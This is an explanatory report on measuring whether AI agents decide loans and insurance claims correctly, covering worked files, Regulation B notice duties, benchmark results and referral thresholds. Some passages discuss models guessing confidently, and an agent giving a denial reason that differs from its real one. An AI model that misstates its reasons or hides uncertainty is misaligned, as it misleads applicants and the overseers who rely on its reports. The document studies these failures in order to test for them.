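# Measuring whether AI decisions on loans and insurance claims are correct

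## How loans and claims are decided, and what a test compares

Underwriting means deciding whether to grant a loan or an insurance policy, and on what terms. Claims adjudication means deciding whether an insurance policy covers a loss and how much the insurer owes. Both must follow a written policy and the law. Software has done parts of this work for decades, but AI agents are newer. They are programs built around a language model that read a whole file, recommend or make the decision, and draft the letter to the customer.

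To show whether such a system decides correctly, a test has to compare its decisions with a standard. Decision alignment is the degree to which the system's decisions match those that a stated standard calls for. The definition doesn't specify which standard to use, and much of the disagreement about testing is about that choice.

### From a loan file to a decision

A loan application is a bundle of documents, most of them irrelevant to the outcome. The artificial mortgage files in *Four-Axis Decision Alignment for Long-Horizon Enterprise AI Agents* (Srinivasan, 2026) are fairly typical: they contain two to three years of tax forms and pay stubs, three to six months of bank statements, a credit report, a property appraisal, and several rounds of letters explaining matters such as a gap in employment or a large deposit. One file is 27,557 characters long, and Srinivasan lists six numbers in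 it that the decision needs: an income of $147,500, a credit score of 779, a property value of $678,000, a loan of $536,000, a debt-to-income ratio of 33.4% and an interest rate of 6.03%.

The debt-to-income ratio is the applicant's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income before tax. A credit score is a number, usually between 300 and 850 in the United States, that summarises how a person has handled past borrowing. A higher score means a lower estimated risk. Each lender has its own written policy, which sets a minimum score, a maximum ratio and often a maximum loan. The underwriter extracts the figures, checks them against these limits, and approves the loan, denies it, offers different terms (a counteroffer) or asks the applicant for missing information.

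A small invented file shows the steps. The lender's policy has three rules:

1. Count only income that documents in the file confirm and that the applicant has received for at least 12 months. If a pay record is missing, ask for it before deciding.
2. The credit score must be at least 660.
3. Monthly debt payments, including housing and the new loan, must not exceed 40% of the income counted under rule 1.

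The lender approves an application that satisfies rules 2 and 3, denies any other, and makes no counteroffers.

The applicant wants to borrow $20,000 over five years at 9.5% interest, with payments of about $420 a month. She lists her income on the form as $6,000 a month. Her pay stubs and tax form confirm $5,200 in wages from a job she has held for three years. Her bank statements and a client contract show that the other $800 comes from freelance work she began five months ago. Her credit score is 702. Each month she pays $1,450 in rent, $340 on a car loan and $110 on credit cards. The new loan would raise the total from $1,900 to $2,320.

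Under rule 1 the freelance income does not count, so her income is $5,200. She passes rule 2. Under rule 3 her ratio is 2,320 / 5,200 = 44.6%, which is over the limit, so the correct decision is to deny. An underwriter who used the $6,000 on the form would get a ratio of 38.7% and approve the loan. Requesting more documents would also be wrong, because the file already has everything needed, including when the freelance work began.

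### From a claim to a payment

An insurer decides a claim by answering four questions. Was this property insured against this kind of loss on the day it happened (coverage)? What caused the damage? Does an exclusion, a clause that removes certain causes or costs from the cover, apply? How much does the insurer owe after subtracting the deductible (the part of each loss that the customer bears), up to the policy's limit? The evidence comes from the policy document, the customer's first report of the loss, repair estimates, letters, and the notes of the adjuster, who investigates for the insurer. The insurer then pays the claim in full, pays part of it, or denies it.

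The cause of a loss often determines the rest of the decision. In one of Srinivasan's artificial claims, a homeowner wants $16,000 for a cracked foundation. An engineer's report attributes the cracks to long-term settling of the building rather than a sudden event. The insurer owes nothing because the policy excludes settling.

This invented claim is less clear-cut. A homeowner's dishwasher hose bursts and floods the kitchen. The policy was in force and covers sudden, accidental escape of water from plumbing and appliances. It excludes damage from leaks that have gone on for more than 14 days and the cost of the appliance that failed. The deductible is $1,000 and the limit is $250,000. A contractor's estimate has four lines, and the adjuster's notes give a cause for each.

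| Item | Estimate | Cause, from the adjuster's notes | Covered amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen flooring | $5,200 | Burst hose | $5,200 |
| Lower cabinets | $2,600 | Burst hose | $2,600 |
| Rotted boards under the sink | $900 | Separate slow leak, months old | $0 |
| New dishwasher and hose | $700 | The appliance that failed | $0 |
| Total | $9,400 | | $7,800 |

The covered loss is $7,800. Subtracting the deductible leaves $6,800, so the correct decision is a partial payment of that amount. A reader who sees the rot might apply the slow-leak exclusion to the whole claim and wrongly deny it, leaving the homeowner $6,800 short. A reader who misses both exclusions would subtract the deductible from the full estimate and pay $8,400, which is $1,600 too much.

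### Scoring models, rule engines and agents

Lenders and insurers use three kinds of software to help decide loans and claims, and a single lender may use all three. A scoring model is a statistical formula, fitted to past records, that turns a fixed set of inputs into a number such as a credit score or an estimated chance of fraud. A rule engine applies written conditions to figures that someone has already entered. A language-model agent starts by reading the loan or claim documents.

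For the $20,000 loan, a scoring model produced the 702. A rule engine could apply rules 2 and 3 without error if someone had typed in $5,200 rather than $6,000. An agent has to find the $5,200 itself by reading the bank statements, noticing when the freelance payments start, and connecting that date with rule 1. A test of an agent therefore needs whole files, while a table of clean inputs is enough to test a rule engine.

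Scoring models are well established. Barr (2025) recalls that Susan Phillips, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, noted the use of AI in consumer loan underwriting in 1997. Mortgage lenders have used automated underwriting software, which combines scores with rules, since the 1990s. *AI in Consumer Finance*, from the advocacy group Consumer Reports, finds various kinds of AI in underwriting, pricing, fraud detection and customer service. There is less evidence on agents. Srinivasan wrote in April 2026 that they were moving quickly from research demonstrations into regulated work, but names no lender or insurer that lets an agent decide alone.

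### The duty to give reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the act through Regulation B, which requires a lender that denies an application to send an adverse action notice. This written notice must either give the specific reasons for the denial or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of the regulation that covers notices, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to send it. If the application is missing information that the applicant could supply, the lender may instead send a notice within 30 days that specifies what it needs and sets a reasonable deadline.

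The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under the regulation, it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. If a lender scores an application and then has someone assess the file, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. A lender may not give "incomplete application" as a reason if the file held enough information for a decision.

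Under these rules, a letter denying the $20,000 loan could not just say "You did not meet our lending policy," which is true but too vague. It also could not cite "Your credit score," because the applicant's score of 702 passed. "Debt payments too high in relation to income" would be acceptable because it is specific and true. A careful letter would also mention the short history of the freelance income, since the applicant would have qualified with that income included.

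If a credit report contributed to the denial, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. That duty comes from a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and according to the CFPB's commentary, a lender that meets it must still give specific reasons for the denial.

The 2026 changes to Regulation B did not alter its rules on adverse action notices. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three amendments in force since July 21, 2026, covering disparate impact (neutral rules that fall harder on one group), statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programs. Two organisations are challenging the changes in court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Older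 material often relies on the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with adverse action notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. The agency withdrew this guidance in May 2025, but the regulation remains in force, and its text on notices contains no exemption for decisions made by software.

States write the rules for home and car insurance, and the wording varies. Under Maryland's *Md. Code Regs. 31.15.07.03*, it is an unfair practice for an insurer to fail, when asked, to explain promptly and reasonably why it denied a claim. It is also an unfair practice to pay a claim without identifying the coverage under which the payment is made. Srinivasan uses a stricter reading of state law, under which a denial letter must refer to the provisions the insurer actually applied. For the dishwasher claim, a letter that met both standards would identify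 the water-damage coverage for the $6,800 and the two exclusions the insurer applied in refusing the $1,600.

Colorado will add requirements for automated decisions on January 1, 2027, when a new law takes effect, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers lending and insurance, including claims adjudication. When software that processes personal data materially influences an unfavourable decision, the company must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, as Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* explains. The person may then ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to review the outcome. Rules that the state's Department of Law has since adopted extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s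 AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### What a test compares

A case is one loan or claim file together with its reference decision, the decision that the tester treats as correct. The $20,000 loan with the answer "deny" is a case, and so is the dishwasher claim with the answer "pay $6,800". A reference decision can also be a request for missing documents, as it would be under rule 1 if the applicant's pay stubs were missing. Some tests also allow a referral, in which the system passes the case to a person instead of deciding it.

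A false approval means approving or paying what the standard would refuse, such as granting the $20,000 loan. A false denial means refusing what the standard would grant, as when an insurer rejects the whole dishwasher claim. The $8,400 payment shows why a tester has to choose the scoring rule in advance. A test that compares only the categories "pay", "pay in part" and "deny" could mark that payment correct, since $8,400 is less than the estimate, but a test that also checks the amount would not.

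A run is one attempt by a system at one case. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so testers often run each case several times. These repeated runs do not count as new cases. A system that overlooks the 12-month condition may well approve the $20,000 loan on every run. Three such approvals show a consistent mistake on one file, but they do not show how the system would handle a file with a different difficulty.

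A cell is one combination of conditions for which a tester reports a separate score, such as one model on one type of case. Suppose a tester runs each of two models three times on ten loan cases and ten claim cases, for a total of 120 runs (2 × 20 × 3). Reporting each model's results separately for loans and claims gives four cells, each with 30 runs but only ten cases. A headline that mentions 120 runs is accurate, but it can make readers overestimate how many different situations each model faced.

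These definitions don't settle where the reference decision should come from, and people disagree about it. The simplest standard is the decision the policy requires. Under that standard, an agent that denies the loan is right, whatever it writes in the letter. A stricter standard also requires correct reasons and steps, so the agent fails if its letter blames the credit score. Others would use the judgement of experienced underwriters and adjusters instead of the policy, along with later outcomes, such as whether borrowers repay. By their standard, the denial itself might be wrong, because an expert might have trusted the freelance income and the applicant might have repaid the loan in full.

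People also disagree about how many cases a test needs, whichever of these standards it uses. Srinivasan's main comparison of agent designs uses ten cases (five loans and five claims).

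## The first view: compare the final decision with the answer the policy fixes

If the policy's answer is the standard, a tester only has to count how often the system's decisions match it and doesn't need to read the letters.

### Why the decision alone might be enough

The decision is what helps or harms people. It determines whether the applicant gets the $20,000, and whether the homeowner with the burst hose gets $6,800 or has to find the money elsewhere. A wrong denial leaves them just as badly off if it is well argued as if it is careless.

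A policy with clear limits also gives the same answer to anyone who applies it. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a test of whether emotional stories sway language models, uses loan scenarios with such limits. An applicant with a credit score of 672 fails a minimum of 680, and one with a debt-to-income ratio of 45.2% fails a limit of 40%. The two authors chose facts that made the answers unambiguous, then checked every answer independently and agreed on all of them. Their agreement is unsurprising, but it shows that a tester can build cases with indisputable answers.

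Finally, competent reviewers work in different ways. One underwriter starts with the tax forms and another with the bank statements. If a file fails both the credit-score rule and the debt rule, one may stop at the score and never calculate the debt ratio. A test of outcomes needs one answer per file instead of the list of every acceptable route that scoring the steps would require. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) measures correctness this way, comparing each agent's final outcome with a reference answer derived from underwriting rules.

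*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to turn the corporate lending policy of Erste Bank, an Austrian bank, into separate rules. The model went through the policy's 90 paragraphs five times and extracted 34 to 36 rules each time. Of the 37 distinct rules, 33 appeared in all five runs, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. This is good evidence that the extraction is stable, though a model can misread a paragraph the same way five times.

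Voboril then had the model check 11 real applications against 36 of the rules. It flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew about and some that the bank's reviewers had missed, but it also raised some false alarms. It sent two checks to a person, one of them because the policy's requirements on capital and cash flow were unclear. When a rule is that vague, the policy doesn't fix an answer, so the tester has to leave the file out or ask an expert.

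Scores on insurance claims depend heavily on whether the test also checks the payout amount. On *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models made the right payout decision 74% to 80% of the time, but got both the decision and the amount right only 48% to 73% of the time.

### The error table

In a set of 100 loan files, the policy approves 85 and denies 15. System A approves all 100. System B reads the files but wrongly approves some and wrongly denies others.

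| Policy's answer | A approves | A denies | B approves | B denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve (85 files) | 85 | 0 | 73 | 12 |
| Deny (15 files) | 15 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

Both systems decided 85 of the 100 files correctly, so both have an accuracy of 85%. System A read none of the files and made all 15 possible false approvals, while System B made 3 false approvals and 12 false denials.

Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce if the system made the same number of approvals and denials but spread them over the files at random:

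kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. System A approves 100% of files and the policy approves 85%, so chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.85 + 0 × 0.15 = 0.85. Its kappa is (0.85 − 0.85) / 0.15 = 0. System B approves 76 files and denies 24, so its chance agreement is 0.76 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.15 = 0.682, and its kappa is 0.168 / 0.318 = 0.53.

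Kappa is also flawed, because it depends on the mix of files. Suppose System B still approves 86% of approvable files and denies 80% of the others, but the tester uses equal numbers of each. Its accuracy falls to 83% and its kappa rises to 0.66. Kappas from tests with different mixes are therefore hard to compare. The four counts in the table are more useful than either summary, since a reader can calculate both from them.

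Neither summary includes the cost of the mistakes. Suppose a false approval costs the lender $3,000 on average in unpaid debt, and a false denial costs it $600 in lost profit. System A's errors cost 15 × $3,000 = $45,000, and System B's cost 3 × $3,000 + 12 × $600 = $16,200. Since each system makes 15 errors, B's errors cost less whenever a false approval costs more than a false denial.

Those figures count only the lender's losses. An applicant whom the lender wrongly turns down may have to borrow at a higher rate or go without. If the tester puts that harm at $2,400 and adds it to the lender's $600, both kinds of error cost $3,000 and the two systems tie at $45,000. The weights can change which system scores better, so the tester should set them, and say whose losses they include, before seeing any results. Errors on insurance claims are a little easier to weight because the files contain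 dollar amounts.

### MortarBench: mortgage questions with known answers

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark for AI assistants that help mortgage officers check applications. It is a joint project of Columbia University and Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company that sells such an assistant and helped to fund the research.

The researchers adapted the benchmark's 47 questions from ones that users had asked a working loan chatbot. One is which deposits count as large. Another is whether the payroll deposits match the employers on the application. The answer is a yes or no for 14 questions, a list of transactions for 27, a list of accounts for five, and a dollar amount for one. The model gets 60 days of bank transactions (34 transactions on average) and the applicant's details in the mortgage industry's standard format.

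Real bank statements can't be published for privacy reasons, so the researchers took summary statistics from 300 of them and generated artificial statements to match. For each question, they then wrote a function that edits the documents so that the question has a chosen answer. If the question asks how many "buy now, pay later" payments there are and the chosen answer is three, the function adds or deletes payments until there are three. It also corrects the applicant's total debts where necessary, so that the documents stay consistent. The researchers made four cases for each question, for a total of 188.

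This editing also lets the researchers balance the answers. Half the yes/no cases have the answer "yes", and half the list cases have an empty list as the answer. An earlier version, Tidalwave and Columbia University's *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report*, had 26 yes/no questions, 20 of which had the answer "yes". A system that always answered "yes" would have scored 77% on the 26 questions, for the same reason that System A scored 85%. It would score 50% on MortarBench's yes/no cases.

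Toles and colleagues report two scores. Exact match gives credit only for a completely correct answer. F1 gives partial credit for lists, using precision (the share of listed items that belong there) and recall (the share of correct items that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct list has three payments and the model lists those three plus a personal loan, precision is 3/4 and recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75 = 0.86, but exact match is 0. Which score is better depends on how the list is used. F1 is suitable if an officer checks each listed payment, since one extra takes little time to check, but exact match is better if software adds up the list, since one extra makes the applicant's total debt wrong.

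The scores below are percentages averaged over three trials. The last column concerns repeated errors.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Exact match with confidence threshold | F1 with confidence threshold | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.0 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 77.5 | 80.4 | 6.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.5 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 72.6 | 4.3 |
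| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.4 | 56.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.5 | 51.2 | 56.7 | 59.8 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 32.3 | 38.5 | 38.3 | 42.4 | 3.0 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since. The basic set-up also made limited use of the models' abilities. Columbia DAPLab's project page, *MortarBench* (2026), compares it to pasting a loan package into a chatbot, and the prompt included an instruction that the models not write out their reasoning.

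Most mistakes on transaction lists were the inclusion of transactions that didn't belong. In an average trial, Gemini made this mistake in about 37 of the 108 cases, and never left out a transaction that did belong. The researchers read 36 of its wrong answers. In 12, Gemini had misclassified a transaction, for example by treating a personal loan as "buy now, pay later". In ten it had accepted figures that didn't match, and in eight it lacked domain knowledge, for example assuming that every wire transfer is international. Giving the models the underwriting guide of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage finance company, didn't help. The guide mostly covers procedure and has little on borderline transactions.

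The confidence threshold is meant to remove the extras. The model rates each transaction it lists from 1 to 5, where 5 means that including it requires no assumptions, and the software drops everything rated below 5. With the threshold, Gemini's cases with extras fell from about 37 to 29 per trial, while its cases with omissions rose from zero to about three. Six of the seven models improved and DeepSeek got worse, although GPT-5.5's gain was small enough to be due to chance.

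These gains may overstate the threshold's effect, for two reasons. The researchers chose the threshold of 5 by trying several values with Gemini and don't mention using a separate set of cases to do so, so Gemini's result may be inflated. The new prompt also asked the models to think out loud and state their assumptions, and some of the improvement may come from that rather than from the threshold.

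#### When a model repeats its mistakes

Toles and colleagues also checked whether errors were random by comparing pairs of cases with the same question and intended answer but different documents. Gemini got the second version wrong 76.0% of the time when it had got the first wrong, and 7.1% of the time when it had got the first right. The ratio of these two rates (the risk ratio) was 10.7, the highest of any model. The rates imply that, of 282 pairs over three trials, Gemini got both versions wrong in about 49 and exactly one wrong in about 31. Random errors at its overall rate of 22.9% would have produced about 15 pairs with two mistakes.

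The researchers conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs in the model. The ratio doesn't quite establish this, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model always gets 70% of the questions right and flips a coin on the rest. An error means the question is one of the hard ones, so the model gets the second version wrong half the time. After a correct answer, it gets the second version wrong only 8.8% of the time, so guessing alone produces a ratio of 5.7. Gemini's 76% is higher than the coin's 50%, but most of the questions ask for lists, and a guess at a list is wrong more than half the time. The manual review of errors is better evidence for false beliefs. Whether the errors come from false beliefs or guessing, the tester learns less from a second version of a question than from a new question.

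#### Questions and whole decisions

Columbia DAPLab quotes an August 2026 headline from Realtor.com, according to which AI mortgage assistants got "Nearly 1 in 4 Answers Wrong". That is accurate for the best models, but the answers are to questions that underwriters ask along the way. No case in MortarBench asks whether to grant the loan. Overlooking a joint account might make no difference to that decision, while overlooking a debt could reverse it. An exact-match score of 77% therefore can't be converted into a rate of correct loan decisions. (The researchers also ran a separate test of how models treat non-English names, with worrying results.)

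*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, July 2026) covers whole decisions. The researchers generated 635 artificial applications for small-business insurance, five for each of 127 types of business, and a 143-page guidebook for deciding them. A human team checked the reference answers, which were to accept 127 applications, reject 345 and refer 163 to a person. A system that rejected every application would score 54.3%.

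With GPT-5.2, a single prompt decided 77.6% of the applications correctly. Adding a search of the guidebook made little difference (76.9%). An agent that checked for missing facts, looked them up and then applied the rules in steps scored 86.5%. The gap was widest on the 127 applications where a decisive fact was missing and the system had no way to find it. The correct decision on these is to refer, which the single prompt did in 56.7% of cases and the agent in 84.3%. The applications and guidebook are artificial, so the scores are better evidence of how the three designs compare than of how any of them would perform at a real insurer.

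### The objection that accuracy rewards guessing

Richardson and colleagues could give credit for referrals because they had built files where referral was the right answer. Most files do contain an answer, but a system may be unsure what it is. If the system then refers the file, ordinary accuracy gives the referral the same score as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this kind of scoring rewards unwarranted guessing and so helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence.

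Suppose a system is unsure about 20 of the 100 files and has a 60% chance of being right on each. Guessing on all 20 would add, on average, 12 correct decisions and 8 wrong ones, while referring them would add nothing to its score. Guessing would raise the score even if the chance of being right were 51%, so a developer who tunes a system for accuracy will end up with one that never refers.

One remedy is to subtract points for errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of assistants that answer from a collection of documents, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A system that is right with probability p scores p − 4(1 − p) on average when it answers, so answering is better than declining only when p is above 0.8. For a penalty of k points, this threshold is k / (k + 1). Guessing on the 20 uncertain files would now score 12 − 32 = −20, so referring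 them, which scores 0, is better.

It is less clear whether the tester should tell the system about the penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* keeps it secret to measure how products behave as sold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting the required confidence in the instructions, since the system otherwise has no information about how cautious to be. The second approach makes more sense for a lender, which knows roughly what its mistakes cost and can put that in the prompt.

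### When referral beats deciding

The right level of caution follows from two costs. Let E be the cost of a wrong decision, R the cost of having a person review the file, and p the probability that the system's decision is correct. Deciding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, and referring costs R. Referral is cheaper when

R < (1 − p) × E, which is the same as p < 1 − R/E.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided that the system's estimates of p are accurate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, had already worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates this rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs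 c, the system should reject whenever the probability of either class lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it should decide only when one class is more than 80% likely.

In lending, the two errors have different costs, so approvals and denials need different thresholds. Using the lender's earlier figures, suppose a review costs $60. A wrong approval costs $3,000, so the system should approve only if it is at least 1 − 60/3,000 = 98% sure that the policy allows the loan. A wrong denial costs the lender $600, so 1 − 60/600 = 90% is enough to deny. The lender would therefore let software deny loans on weaker evidence than it requires to approve them. If it also counted the applicant's $2,400 loss from a wrong denial, it would need to be 98% sure either way. Richardson and colleagues similarly treat an insurer's boundary between deciding and referring as a policy choice that depends on the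 costs of errors, reviews and delay.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, has a formula for the cost of referring a file that includes the errors remaining after review. If reviewers wrongly approve 4% of the files that the system would have approved, then each referral costs $60 + 0.04 × $3,000 = $180, and the threshold for approval drops from 98% to 94%. A lender that assumes its reviewers are perfect will refer too many files. To measure their error rate, it has to test them on files with known answers, as it would test the software.

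The larger difficulty is estimating p. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were known, and cites work showing that his rule does badly when the estimates are poor. Suppose a system overstates p by 5 points and approves a file at a stated 98% when the true figure is 93%. The expected loss on that file is 0.07 × $3,000 = $210, which the lender could have avoided with a $60 review.

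DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on four main tasks, one of which was to predict whether the online lender LendingClub had approved an application. Predictions on this task were therefore compared with what the lender did, which may differ from what its policy required. Each prompt included a statistical hint with a stated accuracy, and after predicting, the model chose to act or to refer the case. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would refer half its cases, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. Without the hints, models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons.

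Telling the models the costs helped, mainly when they also had room to reason. With errors four times as costly as referrals, the correct threshold is 75%. GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower expected cost 64.7% of the time by default and 87.1% when the researchers stated the costs and raised its reasoning effort. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs alone made almost no difference (62.0% to 63.9%), but adding reasoning brought it to 78.8%. Further training raised Qwen to nearly 100%, but the prompt still contained the hint's accuracy, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Real loan files don't state that accuracy, and when the researchers removed the hint, Qwen made up a figure and its score on the loan task fell to 84%.

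### Accuracy and the share of cases decided

A system that refers some cases instead of deciding them needs two scores, coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pairs it with selective risk, the error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both, and plotting one against the other shows the lender's choices. The plot here uses accuracy, which is 1 minus selective risk, in place of selective risk.

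Suppose System B attaches a confidence score to each of its 100 decisions, and the lender accepts only those with the highest scores and sends the rest to reviewers, who make no mistakes. Each review costs $60, and each error costs $1,080, the average for B's 15 errors.

| Files decided | Errors | Accuracy on decided files | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 85% | $16,200 | $0 | $16,200 |
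| 80 | 8 | 90% | $8,640 | $1,200 | $9,840 |
| 60 | 3 | 95% | $3,240 | $2,400 | $5,640 |
| 40 | 1 | 97.5% | $1,080 | $3,600 | $4,680 |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | $0 | $4,800 | $4,800 |

```
Accuracy on
decided files
 100.0% |    *
  97.5% |         *
  95.0% |              *
  92.5% |
  90.0% |                   *
  87.5% |
  85.0% |                        *
        +----+----+----+----+----+
        0   20   40   60   80  100   Files decided
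```

Deciding 40 files is cheapest. Cutting the number from 60 to 40 adds $1,200 in reviews but prevents two errors that would have cost $2,160 in total. Cutting it from 40 to 20 adds another $1,200 and prevents only one error, which would have cost $1,080.

A curve like this requires confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several ways of producing them, using a small model that answered 81% of its questions correctly. The best method trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state. At one setting, the answers it accepted were 95% correct and included 76% of all the correct ones, or about 65% of all answers. Asking the model to rate itself was almost useless. Its ratings had only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, and nearly every answer passed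 the same threshold, including the wrong ones. Almost all the questions were about finding a phrase in a short passage, so the figures won't apply to loan files, but coarse ratings are probably a problem there too. MortarBench's scale has five values, and its cut-off is already at the highest.

Accuracy on the cases a system decides means little without its coverage, the share of all cases it decides. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested selective automation on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Saka reports that the tuned system was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided, and that wrong automatic decisions made up 0.5% of all cases. Since 3.2% of the decided cases were wrong, the system must have decided only about 16% of all cases (0.5 / 3.2) and sent the other 84% to a person. The court had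 found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have matched that accuracy while deciding every case.

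## The second view: the reasons and the steps must be right too

Suppose an agent misreads the lender's minimum credit score as 720 instead of 660. It denies the $20,000 loan because the applicant's score is 702, and never calculates that her debt payments would take 44.6% of her income. A test that checks only outcomes would count this denial as correct, because the policy also requires a denial.

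### Why a wrong reason matters when the decision is right

The misreading causes errors on other files. An applicant with the same income, a score of 702 and total debt payments of $1,900 has a debt-to-income ratio of 36.5%. This applicant qualifies under the policy, but the agent denies the loan. Another applicant, with a score of 730 and a ratio of 44.6%, doesn't qualify but may still get a loan, because an agent that stops at the credit score never applies the debt rule.

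The wrong reason also harms the original applicant, even though she did not qualify for the loan under the policy. If she appeals, she can point out that 702 is above the minimum, and the lender has no other reason on record. The true reason would have been more useful to her. On an income of $5,200, the policy allows debt payments of $2,080 a month. She already pays $1,900, which leaves $180 for a new loan, enough to borrow about $8,500 on the same terms. She could also wait seven months, until her freelance income has lasted long enough to count, and then qualify for the full $20,000 if nothing else has changed.

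A letter can also break the law even when the decision is lawful. Suppose a second agent works out the debt ratio correctly and denies the loan because of it, but drafts a letter that cites the credit score. The decision is right, but sending the letter would violate Regulation B because the credit score wasn't the reason for the denial.

A reader of the letter can check whether the stated reason is true of the file, but not whether it is why the agent denied the loan. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) test this second question by giving models artificial choices between two profiles. They then compare the attribute identified as most important in a model's output with the one that most influenced its choices. A lender could do something similar by changing one fact in a file. Without the $340 car payment, the applicant's ratio would be 1,980 / 5,200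 = 38.1%, so an agent that really denied the loan because of debt should now approve it. If it still denies the loan, the letter omitted at least one reason for the decision.

### InsClaimBench: from single rules to a payment

*InsClaimBench* (October 2026), whose payout scores appeared in the previous section, also tests the judgements that lead to a payout. It has 3,780 artificial claims on car, property and health insurance, grouped into 375 case families. Each family has a base case and variants that the researchers made by changing selected facts.

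Each claim comes with about 23 atomic rules, which are single true-or-false judgements such as whether the event fell within the insurance period. Experts wrote formulas that combine these into three modules. One covers the contract and the claimant's eligibility, another covers the event and its cause, and the third covers the scope of coverage and the exclusions. The insurer owes money only if all three modules pass, and a further calculation gives the amount.

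The worked example is a medical bill of 24,000 yuan. The treatment fell within the policy's waiting period, an initial period when it doesn't normally pay, but an exception for accidents applies, so all three modules pass. Of the bill, 2,000 yuan is for things the policy doesn't cover, and the patient has already received 10,000 from elsewhere, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan.

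Suppose a model overlooks the waiting period. It still pays 7,000 yuan, because the accident exception would have cancelled the waiting period anyway. If the patient had been ill instead of injured, no exception would apply and the insurer would owe nothing, but this model would still pay 7,000 yuan.

The table shows the results for six models, rounded to whole percentages. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show how often the payout decision was wrong when the model judged every rule correctly and when it misjudged at least one.

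| Model | Single rules right | Every rule right | Decision right | Decision and amount right | Wrong decisions, every rule right | Wrong decisions, some rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 37% | 80% | 70% | 14% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 32% | 79% | 73% | 12% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87% | 27% | 77% | 69% | 14% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 92% | 26% | 77% | 65% | 15% | 26% |
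| Kimi K2.6 | 89% | 15% | 80% | 64% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 15% | 74% | 48% | 18% | 27% |

GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.48% of single rules correctly, but got every rule right in only 36.90% of claims. This drop looks alarming and is mostly arithmetic. If its errors were independent, it would get 23 rules right with a probability of 0.9548^23, or about 35%. A tester who split the same policy into more rules would get an even lower figure, so the every-rule score is hard to compare with scores from other tests. (DeepSeek's errors are much less evenly spread. At 87.13% per rule, independent errors would leave only about 4% of claims with every rule right, and it managed 27%.)

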